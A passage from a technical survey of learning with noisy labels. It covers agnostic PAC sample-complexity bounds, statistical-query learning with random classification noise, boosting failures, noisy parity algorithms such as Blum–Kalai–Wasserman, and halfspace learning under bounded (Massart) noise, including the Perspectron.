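examples are enough. For the parities on 100 bits with ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 1.5 million, compared with 7,400 for clean labels. With clean labels, it was enough that every bad rule made at least one mistake. Here all the rules make mistakes, and the sample has to rank them correctly, although chance variation in an error rate shrinks only like 1/√n.

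For an infinite class, the standard proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample from the same distribution. Swapping corresponding examples between the two by coin toss does not change their distribution. The largest gap between true error and sample error therefore depends on how well the class can fit n random signs, which is called its Rademacher complexity. Suppose the sample consists of d shattered inputs, each repeated n/d times. Because the inputs are shattered, one rule can match the majority of the random signs at every input, gaining an advantage of order √(n/d) at each. The total advantage is of order √(dn), or √(d/n) per example, which falls to order ε when n = d/ε².

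Counting the labellings of the sample would add a logarithmic factor to the bound. Talagrand removed this factor in 1994 by chaining, which represents each rule by a series of increasingly close approximations. Successive approximations differ on few inputs, so their error rates rise and fall almost together from one sample to another.

### One formula for every value of opt

The bounds for clean and arbitrary labels are the two ends of a single formula. The smallest excess error that a learner can guarantee from n examples is of order

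√(opt·(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

If opt = 0, only the second term remains, which is the clean-label bound. If opt is a constant, the first term dominates, and the excess error shrinks like √(d/n). Suppose that d = 100 and n = 100,000, and ignore constants and the confidence term. The formula gives an excess error of 0.1% for opt = 0, about 0.4% for opt = 1%, and 1.8% for opt = 30%. Solved for n, again up to a constant factor, it becomes

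n = (d + log(1/δ))·(opt/ε² + 1/ε).

A user who can accept an excess error as large as opt itself therefore needs only about as many examples as with clean labels.

The lower bound in the formula comes from Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi's textbook *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996). Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy explain in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) that the exact form above follows from combining several of the textbook's bounds. The lower bound applies to every learner, including randomized and improper ones.

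ERM's guarantee comes close to this bound, with an extra factor of log(1/opt) on d inside the square root and an extra factor of log(n/d) on d in the second term. In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) proved that no proper learner can avoid the log(1/opt) factor, which multiplies the excess error by √log(1/opt).

Their example has about d/opt inputs, all positive and almost equally likely. Each rule in the class wrongly labels exactly d of the inputs negative. One rule is slightly better than the others because its d inputs are slightly rarer. A proper learner can do no better than choose the d inputs that appear least often in the sample, but many other inputs also look rare by chance. With d = 100, opt of about 1% and a million examples, there are 10,000 inputs that appear about 100 times each. If the best rule's inputs are 10% rarer than the rest,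 the hundred least frequent inputs in the sample will include fewer than ten of them. An improper learner can label everything positive and make no mistakes.

The same paper gives an improper learner, DisagreeingExperts, that avoids the loss unless opt is very small. It looks for two rules that both have nearly the lowest error but often disagree. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so both have a lower error where they agree. For example, if each is wrong on 10% of inputs and they disagree on 4%, then both are wrong on 8%, which is 8.3% of the inputs where they agree. The learner sets aside the inputs where they disagree, repeats the search on the rest, and then runs ERM separately on the inputs it set aside and on those that remain. If it finds no such pair, the good rules are all so similar that ERM alone does well enough. The guarantee has the right first term, but the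 second term contains a factor of log⁵(n/d), which is about 16,000 when n is a thousand times d.

### A learner that attains the bound

Mathiasen and colleagues removed this factor in August 2026 and so matched the lower bound up to a constant. Their method starts from a simpler task, leave-one-out prediction, in which the learner sees n inputs and all but one of their labels, and predicts the missing label. The aim is to make few mistakes in total when each label is hidden in turn.

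The possible labellings of the n inputs can be represented as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ on one input. When one label is hidden, the others leave two possible labellings, which are the ends of an edge, and a prediction picks one of them. A leave-one-out rule therefore directs each edge toward the labelling it predicts. The number of mistakes it makes on the true labelling is the number of edges that point away from that corner.

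With two inputs, the cube is a square. If the class contains only "always positive" and "always negative", and every edge points towards one of these two labellings, the resulting rule predicts that the missing label equals the visible one. It makes no mistakes when the two labels are the same, but when they differ it makes two, while the best member of the class makes one.

In general, let k be the fewest mistakes that any member of C makes on a labelling. The paper proves that some choice of directions leaves at most

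k + 120√(dk) + 7202d

edges pointing away from each labelling. Dividing by n gives the earlier formula, with k/n in place of opt and without the confidence term.

Such a choice exists if no group of labellings has too many edges between its members. To count these edges, the proof uses another predictor, which fits the best rule in C to a random half of the inputs and applies it to an input outside that half. The two labellings joined by an edge agree on the random half, so they lead to the same prediction, which is wrong for exactly one of them. Counting edges therefore amounts to counting these mistakes. On any labelling, the predictor's expected number of mistakes is at most k plus a measure of how well C fits random signs, which is at most 60√(dn). Only the inputs whose edges stay inside the group matter, and restricting the bound to them reduces √(dn) to roughly √(dk). Long's earlier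 construction had a coefficient of 15 on k, so it could not give a guarantee with a coefficient of 1 on opt.

A leave-one-out rule is accurate only on average, while the agnostic guarantee must hold with probability 1 − δ. The full learner divides the sample into thirds. It applies the rule with the first third as training data, applies it again after adding each example from the second third, and averages the predictions. It uses the last third to choose the cutoff above which an average counts as positive. A simple majority vote could double the error, which would not matter if opt were zero but could otherwise raise the coefficient of opt in the guarantee above 1.

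The constant in the theorem is 7 × 10⁸. With d = 100, δ = 0.01 and opt = 0.3, the theorem requires about 1.5 × 10²¹ examples to guarantee an excess error below 10%. The construction also involves a cube with 2ⁿ corners. The theorem settles the order of growth of the sample size but gives little reason to replace ERM, whose extra factor in the sample size is of order log(1/opt), or about 4.6 when opt is 1%.

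### Partial rules and fixed labels

A related method works when rules may be undefined on some inputs, with an undefined prediction counted as a mistake. For example, a halfspace with a margin gives no label to points close to its boundary. If inputs have length at most 1 and the margin is 0.1, the VC dimension of this class is of order 100, however many coordinates there are. ERM can fail for such partial classes, and the best earlier learner's sample size had an extra factor of log²(d/ε) on the d term. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) removes this factor with a deterministic learner that needs only (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to a constant. The learner outputs an ordinary rule that labels every input.

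In the lower-bound example, the same input could receive different labels on different draws. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, November 2026) instead assumes that each input has one fixed label, though possibly one that no rule in C predicts. A learner can then memorise the label of every input it has seen. How much this helps depends on the diameter K of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two rules in C disagree. If K is finite, about K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors and terms for the confidence δ. With d = 100, K = 100,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 100,000 examples.

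Halfspaces over real-valued inputs have infinite diameter, and memorising does not remove the dependence on 1/ε² for such classes. Inputs may almost never repeat, as in the earlier example with a hundred million inputs, in which case memorised labels are of little use.

### Why structured noise needs fewer examples

A comparison of two rules depends only on the inputs where they disagree, because elsewhere they make the same mistakes. Suppose that a rule has excess error ε and disagrees with the best rule on a fraction D of inputs. About nD examples in the sample then bear on the comparison. The best rule should make about nε fewer mistakes, but chance can shift this difference by about √(nD). A single comparison therefore needs n of order D/ε². Choosing among all the rules in a class multiplies this by about d, apart from logarithmic factors:

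n ≈ d·D/ε².

The earlier bounds on true error give the largest possible D under each noise assumption. With clean labels, D is at most ε, so n is of order d/ε. Under bounded noise, D is at most ε/(1 − 2η), so n is of order d/((1 − 2η)ε). Under Tsybakov noise, D is at most of order ε^α, so n is of order d/ε^(2−α). With arbitrary labels, D can be as large as 2·opt + ε, so n is of order d·opt/ε² + d/ε, as in the joining formula.

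The argument is only a sketch, but it gives the right orders of growth. *Improved Algorithms for Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Massart and Tsybakov noise* lists the same expressions as optimal, up to logarithmic factors, for bounded and Tsybakov noise, and attributes them to ERM. For random flips, Arunachalam and de Wolf give a lower bound of order d/((1 − 2η)²ε), where ε is the true error. A true error of ε corresponds to an excess error of (1 − 2η)ε, so their bound agrees with the expression from the sketch.

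The table uses d = 100 and ignores constants, logarithms and the confidence term. The constant for Tsybakov noise depends on α and A.

| Labels | Order of n | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | d/ε | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Bounded noise, η = 0.3 | d/((1 − 2η)ε) | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Tsybakov noise, α = 1/2 | d/ε^(2−α) | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
| Arbitrary, opt = 0.3 | d·opt/ε² + d/ε | 310,000 | 30.1 million |

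Random flips with η = 0.3 are a case of bounded noise with opt = 0.3, so the second and fourth rows can describe the same algorithm, ERM, on data with the same share of wrong labels. At ε = 1%, arbitrary labels still need about 12 times as many examples, because two rules with almost the same observed error may disagree on more than half of all inputs, compared with at most 2.5% under random flips. As with clean labels, ERM needs less data when the noise has this structure, even if the user does not know that it does.

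For Tsybakov noise, Massart and Nédélec's 2006 analysis of ERM left a logarithmic factor between the upper and lower bounds. Hanneke, Wang and Xu closed this gap in August 2026 with a learner that needs (d + log(1/δ))/ε^(2−α) examples, up to a constant factor, once the sample is large enough.

The method resembles DisagreeingExperts. If two rules have almost the same error but often disagree, the labels of the inputs on which they disagree must be close to coin tosses. The learner moves those inputs into a separate region and repeats the search there for even noisier inputs. This produces several regions with different levels of noise. The learner then outputs any rule in C that does well in every region. With high probability such a rule exists, because the target is one. The learner is therefore proper, whereas for clean labels some classes have no optimal proper learner.

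### Choosing which inputs to label

In active learning, the learner sees many unlabelled inputs and requests labels for only some of them, which may save money because labels often cost more than inputs. *Interactive Machine Learning (2025)* gives the standard example of learning a threshold on the line from clean labels. Binary search needs about log(1/ε) labels instead of 1/ε, or about 10 instead of about 1,000 at ε = 0.1%.

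Other classes offer no such shortcut. If the target is an interval that contains only 2% of the inputs, the learner may have to request labels at fifty different points before it finds a positive one. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, handle this variation by comparing their algorithm with the best one for the given class and input distribution. If some algorithm can reach an error of order η with m label requests, theirs needs about m·log|C|. They also prove that improving on the log|C| factor is NP-hard in general.

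With noisy labels, an active learner can at least avoid wasting requests. In the example of nearly fair coins, it can ask only about the d noisy inputs. It needs about 1/γ² labels for each, and since γ is about ε/opt, the total is of order

d·opt²/ε².

For d = 100, ε = 0.01 and opt = 0.3, this is 90,000 labels, compared with 300,000 for a learner that cannot choose which examples are labeled. Hanneke proved in 2025 that an active learner can match this leading term for every class of finite VC dimension. Hanneke, Wang and Xu note that this proof also works by isolating the regions where good rules disagree.

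### One distribution and a growing sample

All the bounds so far are worst cases in which the distribution may depend on n, as in the no-free-lunch proof. In the example of nearly fair coins, γ shrinks as the sample grows. A real data source does not change with the sample size. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) keep the distribution fixed and ask how fast the expected excess error shrinks as n increases. They find that every class with at least two members has one of four optimal rates.

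For a finite class, the excess error falls exponentially with the number of examples n, as e^(−cn), where c depends on the distribution. This happens because the best rules and the next best differ in error rate by a fixed amount. Once the sample is large enough to detect that difference, the chance of picking a worse rule drops exponentially.

Suppose a questioner asks for the labels of inputs one at a time, choosing each input based on the earlier answers. For an infinite class, the rate depends on whether the questioner can continue forever while every possible sequence of answers so far fits some rule in the class. If not, the rate is almost exponential. If so, and the class has finite VC dimension, the excess error shrinks faster than 1/√n, but no specific faster rate holds for every distribution. Examples include thresholds on the line, where the questioner can keep halving an interval,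 and halfspaces over real-valued inputs. Some classes of infinite VC dimension also have one of these two rates, while for others convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

With clean labels, the corresponding rates are e^(−n), 1/n and arbitrarily slow. Noise therefore still slows learning when the distribution is fixed, though less than in the worst-case bounds. The constants depend on the unknown distribution, so a user cannot calculate from these rates how many examples to collect.

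## Algorithms that tolerate random flips, and the case of parity

ERM needs few extra examples when labels are randomly flipped, but computing its output may take exponential time. Faster algorithms usually exist, with parity as the main exception. Many algorithms designed for clean labels use the labels only to compute averages. Random flips scale all these averages by the same factor, so the learner can correct for it and proceed as before.

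### Learning from averages

Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in 1993 and published the full version in 1998. An SQ learner submits queries instead of seeing individual examples. Each query is a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and the learner receives a number within the query's tolerance τ of the average of q(x, f(x)) over the input distribution. The answer may be any number in that range, including the least helpful one. An efficient SQ learner makes at most polynomially many queries, and 1/τ is also at most polynomial.

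Suppose the target is an AND of some of N bits. The usual clean-label algorithm starts with all N bits and deletes bit i as soon as a positive example has xᵢ = 0. A single wrong label can therefore delete a bit that belongs to the target. The SQ version instead asks for

pᵢ = Pr[xᵢ = 0 and f(x) = +1]

with tolerance ε/(2N), and keeps every bit for which the answer is at most ε/(2N). The bits in the target have pᵢ = 0, so the learner keeps them all, and its hypothesis is never positive where the target is negative. Any other bit it keeps has pᵢ ≤ ε/N. Together these bits make the hypothesis wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

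### Correcting for the flips

Since y is +1 or −1, any query has the form q(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)y, where a(x) is the average of q(x, +1) and q(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. Flips leave a(x) alone, but they shrink the label's average at each input from f(x) to (1 − 2η)f(x), so

E[b(x)y] = (1 − 2η) · E[b(x)f(x)].

The learner measures the left-hand side on noisy data and divides by 1 − 2η. In the AND example, suppose that a bit in the target is 0 on 40% of inputs and that 20% of labels are flipped. Then 8% of all examples have xᵢ = 0 and a positive label, so the clean-label algorithm soon deletes the bit. The average of y over the whole sample, counting y as 0 when xᵢ = 1, is 0.08 − 0.32 = −0.24. Dividing by 0.6 gives −0.4, so pᵢ = (0.4 − 0.4)/2 = 0, and the learner keeps the bit.

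Division also magnifies sampling error. To know the clean average within τ, the learner must know the noisy one within (1 − 2η)τ, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives a sample size of

n = 2·ln(2/δ)/((1 − 2η)²τ²).

The table shows the number of examples for one query of the form b(x)y, with τ = δ = 0.01.

| Noise rate η | Factor 1 − 2η | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 106,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 166,000 |
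| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 million |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 265 million |

The number of examples and the running time grow without limit as η approaches 1/2, but only polynomially in 1/(1 − 2η). If the learner doesn't know η, it can run the algorithm with many closely spaced guesses for η and keep the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on fresh noisy examples, since random flips don't change which hypothesis is best.

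No such correction exists when an adversary picks the labels to change. An adversary who changes a fraction η of the labels can shift a correlation by up to 2η in either direction, and can shift different correlations by different amounts. If η is 10% and the learner measures a correlation of 0.24, the clean value is 0.3 under random flips, but it could be anything from 0.04 to 0.44 under adversarial ones, and more data would not narrow that range. The learner can only count the shift as part of the tolerance, which is often tiny. For an AND of up to 100 bits with ε = 0.1, the tolerance is 0.0005, so the guarantee can fail once the adversary controls more than one label in two thousand. The correction also fails under bounded noise, because the factor 1 − 2η(x) varies with the input.

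### Halfspaces with random flips

Rosenblatt's 1958 Perceptron learns a halfspace from clean labels by starting with w = 0 and adding yx to w whenever w misclassifies an example (x, y). Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and some unit vector w* satisfies f(x)(w*·x) ≥ γ for every input, where f(x) is the correct label and γ is the margin. Each update raises w·w* by at least γ and raises the squared length of w by at most 1. After k updates, w·w* is at least kγ and the length of w is at most √k, so k is at most 1/γ². This argument fails when labels can be wrong, because an update on a wrongly labeled example lowers w·w*.

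Bylander adapted the Perceptron to random flips in 1994. Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala later pointed out that an SQ version does the same job. Instead of adding one misclassified example, it adds the average of f(x)x over all the inputs that the current halfspace h misclassifies. This average has the two properties used in the proof, so 1/γ² updates are still enough. Because f(x) − h(x) equals 2f(x) on misclassified inputs and 0 elsewhere, the average is proportional to

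E[f(x)x] − E[h(x)x].

Only the first term involves labels, and the correction replaces it with E[yx]/(1 − 2η).

Without a guaranteed margin, 1/γ² may be very large. Blum and three co-authors therefore discarded a small share of outlying inputs and rescaled the rest, so that a reasonable fraction lie well away from the boundary. The learner classifies those, then repeats the procedure on the remaining inputs. It runs in polynomial time for every input distribution. The learner is improper because it outputs a list of halfspaces applied in turn, but Cohen gave a proper algorithm in 1997.

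### What efficient algorithms pay in examples

With random flips at a fixed rate, a learner with unlimited time needs about 1/(γ²ε) examples to achieve opt + ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm that needs about 1/(γ²ε²). It moves w in small steps along the same corrected average. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1%, ignoring constants, the learner with unlimited time needs 100,000 examples and the efficient algorithm needs 100 million.

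The paper also proves that efficient SQ algorithms need at least about 1/(√γ·ε²) examples, so they cannot avoid the 1/ε² dependence. In the hard case, the target is positive on only about a fraction ε of the inputs, in an unknown direction, and a third of all labels are flipped. An average over all n examples contains a signal of order ε from the positive region, but flips outside it add random variation of about 1/√n, so the signal becomes visible only when n reaches about 1/ε². ERM avoids this by comparing candidate regions directly, which means trying a huge number of directions.

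Knowing the input distribution does not remove the gap. For Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, find that the extra cost depends on p, the probability of the target's rarer label. Their efficient algorithm needs about

N/ε + N/max(p, ε)²

examples at a fixed noise rate, while N/ε would be enough without a time limit. If N = 100, ε = 0.1% and the two labels are equally common, the second term is negligible and the total is about 100,000. If only 0.2% of inputs are positive, the second term is 25 million. The lower bound for efficient SQ algorithms has √N in place of N in that term, or 2.5 million here.

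These lower bounds apply to SQ algorithms and a related class called low-degree polynomial tests. Most known methods for halfspaces belong to one of these classes, so the bounds are good evidence, but not proof, that efficient algorithms in general face the same limits.

### Random flips can defeat boosting

An algorithm that works well on clean labels may fail badly with random flips unless its averages are corrected. Long and Servedio proved this for a large family of boosting algorithms in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2010). These algorithms choose voting weights that minimise the total of φ(y·s(x)) over the sample, where s(x) is the weighted vote and φ is a convex function that decreases towards zero. AdaBoost, the best known of these algorithms, uses φ(z) = e^(−z).

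Their construction has just four equally likely examples, all positive, and two base rules, which output the coordinates x₁ and x₂. The examples are

(1, 0), (γ, 5γ), (γ, −γ) and (γ, −γ),

where the last point appears twice and γ is small. The rule x₁ alone gets all four right. Now let γ = 0.05 and flip 20% of the labels. The weights that minimise AdaBoost's objective are about 0.79 for x₁ and 1.38 for x₂. The vote at (γ, −γ) is then 0.05 × (0.79 − 1.38), or about −0.03, so the combined rule is wrong on half of the clean data.

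A fifth of the copies of (1, 0) carry a negative label, and the exponential penalty on those copies keeps the weight on x₁ small. The votes at the other points are therefore close to zero, and the most effective way to improve them overall is to raise the weight on x₂. This raises the vote at (γ, 5γ) by five units for every unit it lowers the vote at each copy of (γ, −γ). With clean labels, nothing limits the weight on x₁, and it eventually exceeds the weight on x₂.

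For every booster in the family and every noise rate between 0 and 1/2, some value of γ produces the same failure. Stopping early or limiting the total weight does not prevent it. Long and Servedio note that some boosters outside the family do tolerate random flips. These boosters combine their base rules in a branching program instead of a vote.

The corrected Perceptron also handles these four points, which have a margin of γ. Its updates correspond to a different convex loss, the leaky ReLU. For each unit of |s(x)|, this loss charges 1 − η when the vote contradicts the label and gives back η when they agree. At an input that the halfspace classifies correctly, the average charge is

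η(1 − η) − (1 − η)η = 0,

however large the vote. The flipped copies of (1, 0) therefore no longer hold down the weight on x₁. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to this loss, because it can fall below zero.

### Why averages are useless for parity

ten Cate (2026), in *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas*, classifies concept classes that consist of all the formulas built from a fixed set of logical connectives. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, every such class that is efficiently learnable from clean labels is also efficiently learnable with random flips, except possibly the classes of parities. For those, the question is open.

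A statistical query (SQ) learner for parity needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). On N uniformly random bits, different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of any function's correlations with all 2^N parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation above the tolerance τ with a given query. If the oracle answers every query as though the labels were coin tosses, each answer rules out at most 1/τ² possible targets. With N = 100 and τ = 0.001, that is a million out of roughly 10³⁰, so the learner needs around 10²⁴ queries.

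Gaussian elimination escapes this bound on clean data because it uses each example as an exact equation. With noise, the sum of k equations is correct with probability

(1 + (1 − 2η)^k)/2.

For 100 bits, Gaussian elimination adds together about 50 equations to isolate each unknown. At a noise rate of 10%, the value it gives for that unknown is right 50.0007% of the time.

One way around this is to pick 100 examples at random, solve the system as if all their labels were correct, and test the answer on fresh data. This succeeds about once in 38,000 tries, which a laptop can handle. For 1,000 bits, it would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ tries.

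### The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a way to isolate an unknown by adding far fewer equations, but it needs many more examples. Their algorithm divides the 100 bits into five blocks of 20 and groups the examples that have the same last block. In each group, it adds one example to all the others and then discards it, which sets the last block of the others to zero. This step discards at most 2²⁰ examples, or about a million, because there is one per group. Three more rounds clear the second, third and fourth blocks.

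Each surviving equation is now a sum of only 16 original examples, so at a noise rate of 10% it is right 51.4% of the time. About one in a million has x₁ as its only remaining 1, which makes it a noisy reading of s₁. A majority vote over 10,000 such equations is almost always right, but collecting that many takes around ten billion starting examples. The same method finds the other unknowns. At this size and noise rate, guessing a clean batch still takes much less work, but the block method scales better.

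With larger blocks, and a number of blocks that grows like log N, the algorithm needs 2^O(N/log N) examples and a similar amount of time, which is barely subexponential. If we ignore the constant in the exponent and use base-2 logarithms, going from 1,000 bits to 2,000 raises the running time from about 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁸².

The algorithm also shows that some problems can be learned efficiently with random flips but not in the SQ model. If the target depends only on the first log N · log log N bits, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in N, as long as the noise rate stays a fixed distance below 1/2. An SQ learner needs more than polynomially many queries for the same problem.

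*From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026) still gives 2^O(N/log N) as the running time for noisy parity, and ten Cate listed the problem as open that September. AI systems solved many old problems in theoretical computer science that year, but noisy parity is not among the 40 groups of computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, an index dated October 7, 2026.

Recent progress has been on special cases. Chen and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-Noise* (2025), study inputs with only a few 1s. For N-bit inputs with three 1s each, and N^1.4 examples, their method is faster than earlier ones when the noise rate is below N^(−0.7), which is 0.8% for 1,000 bits. Shiu, in *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026), uses a quantum algorithm to generate new noisy examples from old ones, but does not claim that this approach can compete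 with existing methods.

A much faster algorithm for noisy parity could break encryption schemes that cryptographers have built on the assumption that the problem is hard. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a central gap in the case for this assumption in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*. Researchers have shown that random instances of a related problem, learning with errors, are hard if certain other problems are hard in the worst case, but it remains open whether the same is true of noisy parity.

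### Arbitrary labels are no harder for parity on uniform inputs

For most classes, arbitrary labels make learning much harder than random flips do. Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami proved in 2006 that parity is an exception when the inputs are uniformly random bits, by showing how to turn arbitrary label noise into something that looks like random flips.

The learner first draws m random bit strings. For each example and each string v, it tosses a coin, and on heads it adds v to the input modulo 2 and flips the label. Suppose v is 110. Adding v changes x₁ but not x₃, so the parity x₁ + x₃ flips whenever the label does, which preserves any correlation between them. The parity x₁ + x₂ keeps its value because both of its bits change, so flipping the label half the time removes its correlation with the label.

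A given nonempty parity survives all m strings with probability 2^(−m). Suppose the best parity, the one with the lowest observed error, survives. Any pattern in the adversary's wrong labels consists of correlations with other parities, and the squares of these correlations add up to at most 1. After the procedure, the expected sum of these squares is at most 2^(−m). If m is large enough, the new labels are almost indistinguishable from those of the best parity with random flips at rate opt, and an algorithm for random flips will find that parity.

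The best parity usually does not survive, so the learner repeats the procedure about 2^m times with new strings and keeps the output that makes the fewest mistakes on fresh data. If the algorithm for random flips uses n examples, 2^m needs to be somewhat larger than n², so the repetitions increase the running time only polynomially. Combining this with the block method gives an agnostic learner for parity on uniform inputs that runs in time 2^O(N/log N) for a fixed ε. In 2008, Kalai, Mansour and Verbin obtained the same running time for every input distribution, using a form of boosting designed for arbitrary labels.

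## Bounded noise: reaching η + ε but not opt + ε

With bounded noise, a learner with unlimited computing time can reach error opt + ε, where opt is the average flip probability. For halfspaces under an arbitrary input distribution, the known efficient algorithms reach only η + ε, where η is the upper bound on the flip probability. The two guarantees are the same under random flips, but η can be much larger than opt under bounded noise.

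In the earlier case, 1% of inputs have a flip probability of 0.4 and the rest have none, so opt is 0.4% and η is 40%. The target disagrees with only 0.4% of the labels, so a hypothesis's true error can exceed its observed error by at most 0.4 percentage points. With ε = 1%, a guarantee of opt + ε limits the observed error to 1.4% and the true error to 1.8%. A guarantee of η + ε allows an observed error of 41% and a true error of up to 41.4%, which is little better than guessing.

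Correcting labels can weaken an efficient learner's guarantee. If random flips affect 40% of all labels, an observed error of 41% means a true error of at most 0.01/0.2 = 5%. If someone then corrects every wrong label outside 1% of the inputs, the bound on the observed error stays at 41%, but the bound on the true error rises from 5% to 41.4%. *Classification Under Misspecification* explains that algorithms for random flips are usually tuned to a uniform noise rate, so even a reduction in noise can break them.

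The guarantee is more useful when η is small. If no flip probability exceeds 2% and ε = 1%, then η + ε is 3%.

### Why one convex loss is not enough

Sloan asked in 1988 whether an efficient algorithm could learn even an OR of bits with bounded noise, and Cohen asked the same about halfspaces in 1997. In 2003 Avrim Blum drew attention to a version that sounds almost trivial, finding a hypothesis with 49% observed error when flip probabilities are at most 1%. Nobody could do this efficiently for every input distribution until *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns halfspaces to error η + ε.

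Their algorithm uses the leaky-ReLU loss from the corrected Perceptron, with a parameter λ in place of η. Assume that the halfspace predicts the sign of w·x, since an extra coordinate fixed at 1 can take the place of the threshold. A wrong prediction then costs (1 − λ)|w·x|, and a correct one gives back λ|w·x|. If the halfspace mispredicts the label at x with probability err(w, x), its average loss there is

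err(w, x)(1 − λ)|w·x| − (1 − err(w, x))λ|w·x| = (err(w, x) − λ)|w·x|.

When λ is slightly above η, the target's loss is negative at every input off its boundary, because it mispredicts the label at x with probability η(x), which is below λ. The loss is convex in w, so gradient descent can find weights whose average loss is also negative. Without the factor |w·x|, the average loss would equal the observed error minus λ, so a negative average would mean an error below λ. The factor gives more weight to inputs far from the boundary, so a negative average doesn't guarantee this.

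This does no harm under random flips, because with λ = η the target's loss is zero everywhere and every disagreement with the target adds to the loss. Under bounded noise, correctly classified inputs with clean labels reduce the loss by an amount that grows with |w·x|, and a halfspace may reduce it further by misclassifying inputs close to its boundary.

For example, suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (−0.06, 0.08) are equally likely and always labelled positive, and λ is 0.4 because the learner knows only that η is at most 0.4. Among weight vectors of length at most 1, (0.99, 0.13) has the lowest average loss, −0.18, but it misclassifies the second input. Vectors that classify both inputs correctly have an average loss of at least −0.16. Minimising the loss therefore gives an error of 50%, even though every label is correct.

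Changing the loss does not help, because Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that for every decreasing convex loss and every small margin γ, there is a distribution with bounded noise on which the minimiser's error is at least η/(8γ) or 1/2, whichever is smaller. For η = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, this bound is 1/2. Uneven noise also caused trouble in experiments on a census dataset, where *Classification Under Misspecification* found that extra label noise outside a minority group could make standard algorithms much less accurate on that group.

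The 2019 algorithm keeps the leaky-ReLU loss but uses the resulting halfspace only far from its boundary. If the average loss is negative, there must be some cutoff T such that the observed error is below λ among inputs with |w·x| ≥ T. To see why, note that |w·x|, which is at most 1, is the fraction of cutoffs between 0 and 1 that x passes. The average loss is therefore an average over cutoffs of

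E[(err(w, x) − λ) · 1{|w·x| ≥ T}],

and this quantity must be negative for at least one T.

The algorithm finds such a cutoff on a sample, fixes its predictions for the inputs that pass it, and repeats the process on the rest. In the example, a cutoff of 0.5 keeps only (1, 0), which the halfspace classifies correctly, and the next round handles the other input. The output is a list of halfspaces applied in turn, so the learner is improper. When there is no margin, the algorithm first removes outliers and rescales the remaining inputs, a technique that Blum and three co-authors had introduced for random flips.

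With a margin, the error can fall slightly below η if opt is much smaller than η. For a margin of γ = 0.1, the proof gives an improvement of about 0.01 percentage points in the 1% case.

*Classification Under Misspecification* gave the first proper learner for η + ε in 2020. The paper treats learning as a game in which an opponent looks for a band around the current halfspace's boundary where the loss is high, and the learner updates its weights using the examples in that band. The paper also gives a polynomial-time method that uses only a hypothesis's predictions to turn it into a halfspace whose observed error is at most ε higher. With bounded noise, a proper learner can therefore match any efficient improper one to within ε.

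### The Perspectron

Both algorithms need many examples because they estimate losses within regions that may contain only a fraction ε of the inputs. The Perspectron of Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoids this by using every example and giving more weight to those near the current boundary. As in the Perceptron proof, inputs have length at most 1 and the target's unit weight vector w* has margin γ.

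The algorithm starts with w = 0 and draws one fresh example (x, y) per step. It then updates

w ← w + s·c·yx/(|w·x| + γ),

where s is the step size and c is 2(1 − η) if the current halfspace mispredicts y and 2η if it predicts y correctly. If η = 0, only mistakes change w, as in the ordinary Perceptron. If η = 0.4, a mispredicted label counts 1.5 times as much as a correctly predicted one.

The divisor offsets the factor |w·x| that caused the problem with the leaky-ReLU loss. With γ = 0.1, an example on the current boundary has weight 10, and one with |w·x| = 0.9 has weight 1. The added γ keeps the weight finite, so a single example cannot move w too far.

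The proof shows that a halfspace with too high an error comes with a certificate of its own failure: a direction, computable from examples, that leads towards w*. Let u be the average of c·yx/(|w·x| + γ) over the data. The claim is that

u·(w* − w) ≥ 2(err(w) − η),

where err(w) is the observed error of the current halfspace. It is enough to check each input x separately.

If the current halfspace agrees with the target at x, the contribution to the left-hand side is

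2(η − η(x)) · (|w*·x| − |w·x|)/(|w·x| + γ).

The fraction is never below −1, so the contribution is at least 2(η(x) − η). If the halfspace disagrees with the target, the contribution is

2(1 − η(x) − η) · (|w*·x| + |w·x|)/(|w·x| + γ).

The margin makes this fraction at least 1, so the contribution is at least 2(1 − η(x) − η). The halfspace mispredicts the label with probability η(x) in the first case and 1 − η(x) in the second, so each bound equals 2(err(w, x) − η). Averaging over the inputs proves the claim.

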